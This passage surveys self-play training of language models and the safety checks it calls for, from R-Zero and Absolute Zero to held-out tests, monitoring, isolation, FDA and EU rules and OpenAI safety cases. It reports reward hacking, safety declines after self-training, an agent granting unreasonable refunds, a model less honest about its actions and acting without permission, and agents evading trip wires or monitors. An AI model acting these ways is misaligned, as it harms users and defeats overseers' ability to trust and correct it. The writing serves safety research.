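A system can't check most questions by running a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dispensed with an outside check and let the solver's own answers determine what counts as correct. They made two copies of a model, called the Challenger and the Solver, and repeated the following round:

1. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label.
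2. The Challenger trains on the reward that peaks at one half, where r is now the share of answers that match the label. The program subtracts a penalty if the batch contains many similar questions.
3. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those for which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers match the label.
4. The Solver trains on these questions, earning 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

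The third step discards questions to which the Solver nearly always gives the same answer. The Solver would learn little from these, because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer to a question earns the same reward. A vanishing gradient has a similar effect and a similar cause, since both problems arise when one network does its task too well.

The vote can also reinforce mistakes. If the Solver gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the wrong answer will usually become the label, and the question will usually pass the filter. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, so it is even more likely to win the next vote. This is closer to the way the K + 1 classifier reinforces its current guess about an unlabelled image than to any GAN failure. FixMatch limits that risk by accepting a guess only when confidence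 is at least 95%, whereas R-Zero trains on questions where agreement is between 30% and 70%.

Each round took 15 training steps. According to VentureBeat, the accuracy of the voted labels, measured against a much stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. The questions had become harder, so the Solver's votes were less reliable. Average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose at first and then declined.

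| Model size | Before | 15 steps | 30 steps | 45 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. All three models ended well above where they began, and the larger ones peaked later. R-Zero also scored about three points higher in mathematics than Absolute Zero when Huang and colleagues trained both from the 4-billion-parameter model. Labels that are often wrong can evidently still be useful for a while, although R-Zero had the advantage of practising mathematics directly.

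Falling label accuracy is a simpler explanation for the decline than GAN-like circling. R-Zero's two models are not direct opponents, because the Challenger gets no extra reward for making the Solver fail more than half of the time. Falling accuracy also fits the earlier decline of the smaller models, whose votes are probably worse. But it can't fully explain the decline, because the largest model was still improving in the third round, when more than a third of the labels were wrong.

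### Answers scored by a reward model

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, applied self-play to general instructions, such as requests for advice or explanations. Good answers to these can differ, so even a vote is impossible, and a fixed reward model scores each answer instead. In the simplest version, the solver trains to raise the average score and the proposer to lower it. This is a minimax game like the original GAN's, and they cite the instability of GANs as a reason for using one network in both roles. Sharing a network saves memory, but the solver's and proposer's goals still conflict.

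Unlike Absolute Zero, this game gives the proposer no incentive to avoid impossible tasks. After 500 rounds of training, one of its instructions was a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000 rounds, another was a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The tasks had become harder partly because they had become unreasonable. A penalty for drifting from the original model discourages meaningless text, but in some experiments the game still degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense".

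With one reward model, the solver learned to exploit the score by answering most instructions in Python code, even when code was clearly unhelpful. GAD's student similarly exploited its frozen discriminator by giving very long answers.

Kuba and colleagues added a second score to both roles' rewards, with the original model awarding up to seven points for qualities such as a clear instruction and a useful, well-organised answer. The proposer now benefits when the exchange makes sense, so the game is no longer purely competitive. They report that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely", though the original model is a fixed judge that the players might eventually learn to exploit.

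The measured gains were moderate. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama. The full method won 40.6% of the comparisons, the purely competitive version 40.1%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions 40.9%. Two identical models would each win about a third, with the rest ties. Self-play removed the need for existing instructions with almost no loss of quality, but all three methods relied on a reward model that had already learned what people tend to prefer.

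### Loss of variety

A proposer can also settle on a few kinds of question. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of R-Zero's questions stopped growing early in training, at about the time the Solver's scores levelled off. The researchers suggest that this can happen with natural-language questions because they lack a constraint comparable to the rules of a board game. Restricting the words available to the proposer kept its questions varied throughout the run.

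This failure has much the same mechanism as mode collapse. A reward that scores each question separately, like an ordinary discriminator, scores near-copies of a good question as highly as the original. R-Zero's repetition penalty counters this in much the same way as minibatch discrimination. Removing the penalty lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 49.07 to 45.76. One important difference is that nobody can list the questions a proposer should have asked, whereas a GAN's training data define what its generator has left out.

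The solver loses variety too, but because training keeps raising the probability of whatever has already earned a reward. Chae and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell throughout Absolute Zero's training, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning on collected problems, which has no proposer. The solver's loss of variety therefore resembles mode collapse mostly in name. Entropy did stay higher when the proposer wasn't trained, probably because the shared network then received fewer updates pushing in the same direction.

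### What has kept improvement going

Several studies in 2026 looked for ways past these plateaus. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the reward in self-play separately from the gate, the filter that determines which proposed tasks enter training. Earlier work had often changed both together. With a strict gate, training remained stable under every reward they tried, even one that only measured whether the solver's answers agreed with each other. Without the gate, no reward prevented collapse. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) interprets this study slightly differently, concluding that collapse is the default if either the gate or the reward fails.

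Surprisingly, they found that giving the proposer access to correct answers makes training collapse faster if the solver's reward depends only on agreement with itself. The proposer then writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver learns more quickly to repeat one answer, because it can earn the reward whether or not that answer is correct. R-Zero also has a gate, but it relies on the solver's agreement with itself and did not prevent the decline, so what a gate checks probably matters as much as having one.

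Checking answers perfectly doesn't ensure that the tasks are worth solving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, worked with theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof. They attribute the plateaus of earlier methods to the proposer learning to write artificially complicated problems, which earn a reward but don't help the solver. Their method adds a third role, the Guide, which scores each problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to a set of unsolved target problems. These targets give the proposer a direction that its reward alone did not. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each.

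*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the proposer for how much a hint helps the solver, which is harder to fake than difficulty. The proposer writes an interactive environment as a program, such as a word game with several turns, and a hint to go with it. The solver tries the environment with and without the hint, and the proposer's reward is the difference between the two scores. If the solver scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible, because the hint can't help, or trivial, because the solver doesn't need it. A proposer could still cheat with a game of pure guesswork in which the hint reveals a secret number, so the reward needs other safeguards.

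SPADE also gives the proposer documents from a large text collection and a memory of earlier environments. Liu and colleagues argue that a model working only from its own knowledge can't set challenges that go beyond that knowledge, and they found both additions critical. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the best method with a fixed set of environments. This is evidence that self-play can work on models larger than those in the 2025 studies. However, the documents reintroduce outside data, which self-play was supposed to make unnecessary.

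For tasks that no program can check, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train the judge along with the other two roles. A fixed judge stops being useful once the solver has mastered every distinction it can make. Letting the judge learn from its own scores would only reinforce its biases, so the researchers use pairs of answers whose order they assume from how each was produced:

- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same task, since only the solver trains to answer well.
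- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task should beat the solver's answer in one go.

The second kind of pair trains the judge, much like a discriminator, to score the solver's current answers below better ones. The first kind instead trains it to score the solver's answers higher. Either ranking may be wrong in a particular case. For example, the proposer and the solver begin as the same model, so their answers may differ little at first.

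J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods it was compared with, including R-Zero, got worse after two. Its average lead was 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 on tasks without them. The judge started as an existing reward model, so this system also relied on earlier training.

### Safety behaviour after self-training

None of these rewards covers how a model responds to a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues noticed a possible warning sign in the version of Absolute Zero that started from Llama-3.1-8B. In one chain of reasoning, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and said such reasoning appeared occasionally, which is too vague to show whether self-play made it more common. The sentence also doesn't establish that the model has such an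 aim. Zhao and colleagues concluded that self-play still needs human oversight.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared models' safety before and after self-training. On standard collections of harmful requests, four of Absolute Zero's Qwen models responded safely less often after self-training, as did AgentGen, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on planning tasks it had generated. When the researchers repeated Absolute Zero's training and tested two models every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. A third system, which learns to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on such sites.

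The decline occurred even though the self-written tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful, and the makers of the finished system did not foresee it. The model probably became less likely to refuse because it is rewarded for completing tasks and never for refusing them, so nothing in training maintains that behaviour. No GAN failure closely resembles this one. Both networks here can do exactly what they are rewarded for, and the decline will not appear in any training score.

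Shao and colleagues compared each model with its earlier version, which doesn't show that writing its own tasks made the model less safe. A model trained for equally long on harmless problems written by people might also have become less safe. Absolute Zero's Qwen models were base models, which have had little training in refusing requests, so their results may not carry over to a finished assistant. However, AgentGen started from a finished assistant and also became less safe.

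Safety can also deteriorate without any change to a model's parameters. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent summarise strategies from its past work and consult them later. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In a simulated customer service job, an agent with a memory behaved safely for 50 rounds, so a test at that point would have shown no sign of a problem. Its behaviour then got abruptly worse by round 60, after it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

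The repairs helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9%. Brief safety training after self-play raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-play.

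## Which safety measures the failures call for

Anyone who watched only Absolute Zero's training scores would have missed the decline in safe responses. A hospital that relied on a discriminator's score would also have missed a translator that swapped healthy and diseased patients. Both cases support an argument for outside checks, which goes as follows:

1. A label is a point at which a person states what the system should do. Training with fewer labels means fewer such points.
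2. Something else has to fill the gap, such as a discriminator, a vote, a reward model or a program that checks answers.
3. This substitute can fail while its own scores look normal.
4. If a mistake would be costly, somebody should therefore check the system by means that are independent of its training.

The third step has the best evidence, including both of these cases. The first step is weaker because people also guide a system when they choose its data. A collection of bird photographs reflects a good deal of human judgement even if nobody has labelled any of them.

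A score is independent only if researchers did not use it to train the generator or to choose which saved copy to keep. Using a score to choose a copy makes it part of the training, so a good value is no longer separate evidence that the generator works. Many published FID figures have this problem.

How much harm an error does depends on how the output is used. In the interview with Conn, Goodfellow mentioned adversarial networks that propose molecules for new drugs. A bad proposal wastes some laboratory time, but chemists test a molecule long before a patient takes it, so the independent check already exists. A hospital that shows doctors translated scans has no such check unless it adds one.

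### Where the argument comes from

Most of the steps appear in a paper published two years after the first GAN. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents, defined as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot's developers might want to reward it for how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do such an inspection for every training example. They instead use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can then earn its reward by covering the dirt.

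The phrase "silent and unpredictable bad decisions" also comes from this paper, but there it refers to systems that meet inputs unlike their training data. The argument above combines that problem with reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues treat separately. Their warning that reward hacking often goes undetected inside a larger system does connect the two.

They also saw adversarial training as a possible remedy. In a setup they compared to GANs, a second network could search for situations that the agent rates highly but a person would rate poorly. This would work only if the second network were more capable than the agent, and a person would still make the final judgement. They also suggested training the reward in advance and then freezing it, though they noted that it could not be improved afterwards. A frozen reward can also fail badly, as it later did with Chi and colleagues'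 student, which gave 1,300-token answers.

Amodei and colleagues' most useful suggestion for a developer with few labels is to combine many easily collected signals, such as the user's reaction, with a few thorough evaluations. An agent that hides a mess under the rug may please the user, but the user's reaction then no longer predicts what a detailed inspection would find. They expected that an agent rewarded for doing well in inspections would learn not to hide messes, even if inspections were rare. They offered this as a direction for research and had no experiment to support it.

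This leaves open when checks should become compulsory. In the 2017 interview, Richard Mallah asked at what point developers should "strictly implement all of the 200 different types of safety techniques". He was slightly concerned about how quickly AI systems were becoming more general, but did not think that AI had reached that point yet.

Mallah draws the line according to how general a system is, whereas the argument here depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A network that can only translate brain scans would fall below any such line, but it could still harm patients. Generality matters more for agents, because nobody can list in advance everything a general agent might do.

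### Four objections

Many GAN failures are mostly harmless because they are easy to see. When BigGAN collapses, the pictures turn to rubbish and the researchers go back to an earlier copy. For a program that draws imaginary faces, that may be all the safety anyone needs. But the failures that people notice are a biased sample, because some are hard to see. Metz and colleagues could hardly see the missing colours in their generated digits, and radiologists could not tell artificial X-rays from real ones.

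Laboratory tests also find only the problems somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. This partly supports the sceptic, since the company found the problem before a wide release, but it did so by letting a few people use the model and watching closely.

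The second objection is that gradient penalties have made training stable. This is largely true for known recipes on familiar data. But penalizing the discriminator's slope addresses the circling, and several of the other failures can occur even when training has fully converged. The translator that swaps healthy and diseased patients is at an equilibrium, because the discriminator can't improve and changing the translator wouldn't reduce its loss. Stable training is therefore little evidence that the translator preserves patients' diagnoses.

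The objection that image generators tell us little about agents is harder to answer. Both use a learned score, and language models have exploited such scores in ways that the mathematics of the discriminator helps explain. But no GAN failure resembles the loss of refusals after self-training, and an image generator has no access to anything it could damage. The case for restricting agents should therefore rest on evidence from agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes one example from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model targeted the open-source platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task.

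Systems trained with plenty of labels are also unpredictable, so a shortage of labels can't be the root cause of the problem. The object recognisers that Goodfellow described as easy to fool had learned from millions of labelled photographs. He and his colleagues could control a recogniser's answer with grainy images, even when the images reached it through a camera.

Labels make it easy to test a network. A developer with 10 million labelled house numbers can set aside 10,000 and measure the error rate on them, but someone with 20 labelled digits can't spare any. A shortage of labels therefore affects testing at least as much as training. It makes sense to reserve some labels for testing, even when every label seems precious for training. A labelled test still has limits, because it won't include images that somebody has altered to fool the network.

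### How many labels a check needs

An independent check can require surprisingly few cases. Suppose an expert examines n randomly chosen cases from real use and finds no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors were e, the chance of this result would be (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the number of clean cases needed to rule out an error rate of e or more with 95% confidence.

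| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Expert time at five minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

The number of test cases needed doesn't depend on the size of the training set. A few hundred careful labels can test a system that learned from a million unlabelled images, so testing doesn't cancel out the labels saved in training. If the expert finds one error, ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 470 cases, compared with 299 if the expert finds none.

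These figures hold only if the expert knows the right answer, the test cases come from the place where the system will work, and nobody has tuned the system on those cases. They also assume that people test the system once and then use it. If an expert has to review every output for as long as the system runs, most of the saving disappears.

### Repeated runs and stopping rules

The obvious measure for unstable training is to train several times from different random starts and report the spread. The same formula applies, with runs in place of cases, so 50 good runs rule out a failure rate above about 6%. Lucic and colleagues used 50 runs for each variant. Repeated training does reveal instability, as the wide range in Sedeño and colleagues' 30 runs showed.

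Repeating training runs takes very little human effort but a great deal of computing. It is reasonable for small networks, but nobody will do it 50 times for the largest ones. Repetition matters to a developer who intends to retrain on new data, because each retraining may turn out badly even if the last one went well. It is unnecessary for someone who plans to use one saved generator and never retrain it, since they can test that generator directly.

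A stopping rule ends a training run when measurements of its saved copies get worse. It handles runs that go wrong late, like those that produced BigGAN's best generators. The amount of human labelling it requires depends on the measurement. FID needs no new labels, but DatasetGAN used labelled photographs to choose which version of its network to keep. The final test then needs different photographs, or the chosen version will look better than it is.

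### Auditing what a generator leaves out

A coverage audit compares the variety of a generator's output with that of the real data. Someone first has to decide which groups or features matter. Suppose 2% of the people in a collection belong to one group. A faithful generator would produce at least one face from that group in a sample of 149 about 95% of the time, so an audit of that size will usually reveal if the group is missing altogether.

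It takes more work to detect a group that appears half as often as it should. In 1,000 faces, a faithful generator would produce about 20 from the group and the faulty one about 10. An auditor who flags any generator that produces 12 or fewer will catch the faulty one about 79% of the time and wrongly flag the faithful one about 4% of the time. Checking the faces at ten seconds each takes one person under three hours.

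Software such as Bau and colleagues' segmentation network can do much of the counting, although that network itself learned from human labels. The birthday test doesn't require a list of groups, but it can't show what is missing, so it works better as an initial warning than as an audit.

Neither method can find a gap that nobody has thought of and that doesn't produce duplicates. Asking people who know the data, such as the doctors who treat a rare disease, would probably help more to find such gaps than another score.

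### Expert review and abstention

Of these failures, invented features take the most work to check, because the expert needs a reference for each patient, such as a second scan or a diagnosis from another source. To rule out a serious error in 1% of patients, a hospital would need about 300 patients with such a reference, which for some tasks means scanning 300 people twice. But the hospital can do this once, before it starts using the system.

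Abstention means the system declines to answer when it is unsure and passes the case to a person. The street-number reader, an early example, matched human accuracy when it left about one photograph in nine for people to read.

A network can also abstain on unfamiliar inputs. *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (Marquart, 2017) describes a detector from Fuxin Li's team at Oregon State University for images altered to fool a network. The detector checks whether an image seems to come from the same distribution as normal ones. It caught 90% of the altered images and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the normal ones.

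At those rates, most of the alarms in a hospital could be false. Suppose one input in 100 is unusual, and a detector with a 10% false alarm rate screens 10,000 inputs. It flags 90 of the 100 unusual inputs and 990 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so experts have to review 1,080 cases, of which only one in twelve is unusual. That may still be worth it if a mistake could kill someone.

Abstention fails when a generator makes the same mistake every time and so shows no uncertainty. A detector of unusual inputs doesn't help in that case, because it doesn't flag an ordinary scan that the generator translates badly. For medical images, abstention can therefore supplement testing against a reference but is a poor substitute for it.

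### Systems trained on automatic rewards

For an agent or language model, a held-out check is a test whose result never enters the reward. RARO withheld the verifier from training and then used it to grade the model. Shao and colleagues' safety tests on Absolute Zero were also held-out checks. Such tests take fairly little work to repeat, because people write the questions once and a program can often score the answers.

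One such test recently stopped a release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is evidence that separate tests can catch a problem in time, but it doesn't show how many problems they miss, since a failure that no test finds doesn't lead to a cancelled release.

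A held-out check is useful only while it plays no part in training. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI uses monitors to check this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. If the reward also depended on the reasoning, training would favour reasoning that looks good to the grader, and the monitors would become less informative. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models in this way. It found no clear harm but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and still aims to avoid the practice.

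Amodei and colleagues proposed a more active check called a trip wire, in which developers plant a weakness that the agent could exploit but shouldn't, and stop the agent if it does. They acknowledged that a capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it, and do something less obvious instead. The same concern applies to any test that an agent can recognise.

Limits on access reduce the damage when the checks fail. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors most uses of these models because it no longer relies on isolation alone. The evidence that these layers work comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that they do.

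The drawbacks are easier to document. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Qualified staff therefore have to be available day and night. Stricter isolation also delays research, and in August 2026 OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure systems.

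Few developers need all of these measures. Amodei and colleagues point out that a system that only gives people recommendations can do fairly limited harm, while one that directly controls machinery can do damage that people may be unable to correct. A small model that practises Python puzzles on an isolated computer needs a sandbox and a few safety tests. An agent that can send money or run programs on the internet needs much more, regardless of how many labels were used to train it.

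### What regulators ask for

Medical devices are the clearest case of a use where errors can do serious harm, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them in the United States. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft in which the agency asks manufacturers to manage risks over a product's whole life. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA now expects developers to test a device on representative groups of patients, deal with bias at the start, and monitor performance after the device goes on sale. Testing on representative groups amounts to a coverage audit.

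FDA guidance makes recommendations that do not bind manufacturers. An FDA agenda places the final version of this document on its B-list of lower-priority topics. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

Final guidance on planned changes to AI devices, which the National Law Review dates to August 2025, lets a manufacturer describe future adjustments to a model in advance. This matters for adversarial networks because a retrained generator can differ a lot from the previous one. A sensible plan for a device that uses these networks would repeat the tests after every retraining.

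In August 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on devices whose output depends on generative methods, which seems to include a GAN that translates scans. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper would rate risk on two scales. One runs from devices that only give information to devices that act on their own, and the other measures how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. The FDA also recognises in the paper that hallucinations can look entirely credible.

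Nobody can test every possible input to such a device, so the FDA suggests assessing it somewhat as hospitals assess doctors. The device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety. The manufacturer would then confirm that it works under realistic conditions, and here the paper offers a range of methods:

- running the device on existing patient records
- running it alongside normal care ("shadow deployment")
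- having clinicians judge its answers
- carrying out a full study with new patients, if the risk justifies one

All of these are independent checks in the sense used here, listed roughly from cheap to expensive. But National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is not even draft guidance and sets no current expectations. The FDA invited comments until 19 October 2026.

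The European Union's written rules go further. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, they must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Retraining a generator on its own pictures carries a similar risk. The article gives no error rate, so much depends on technical standards and on who interprets "appropriate".

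These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In the Act's original text, these included many medical devices.

### What OpenAI has promised

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to industries where failures can kill people. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something similar for the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before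 continuing any such training run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Several of the guidelines in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* closely match the failures in this field. The article lists manual review of training data and penalties for models that exploit their test environments. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, for the reason given above. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which training can't proceed. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to the use of a finished model.

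*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives a fuller account of the rules for people. After the training team writes its safety case, another staff member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the cause and publish its conclusions.

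A dissent report is a good idea because it gives someone the job of looking for what the scores don't show. It takes a few days of a skilled person's time, a trivial expense beside that of a large training run. The main weakness is that everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. The guidelines give auditors and an internal oversight committee access to the documents, but their value will depend on whether the auditors and committee can stop a run in practice. The blogger thezvi doubts that the plan would be enough, but considers it far better than current practice if OpenAI carries it out fully.

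By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that these requirements slow the release of new models. OpenAI soon asked for common rules, which a company has reason to want when it accepts delays that its competitors may not.

OpenAI's proposal, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), would require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. This is one answer to Mallah's question about where the line should be. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements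 that come from step-by-step reasoning. The perplexity values OpenAI has published for its own models come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
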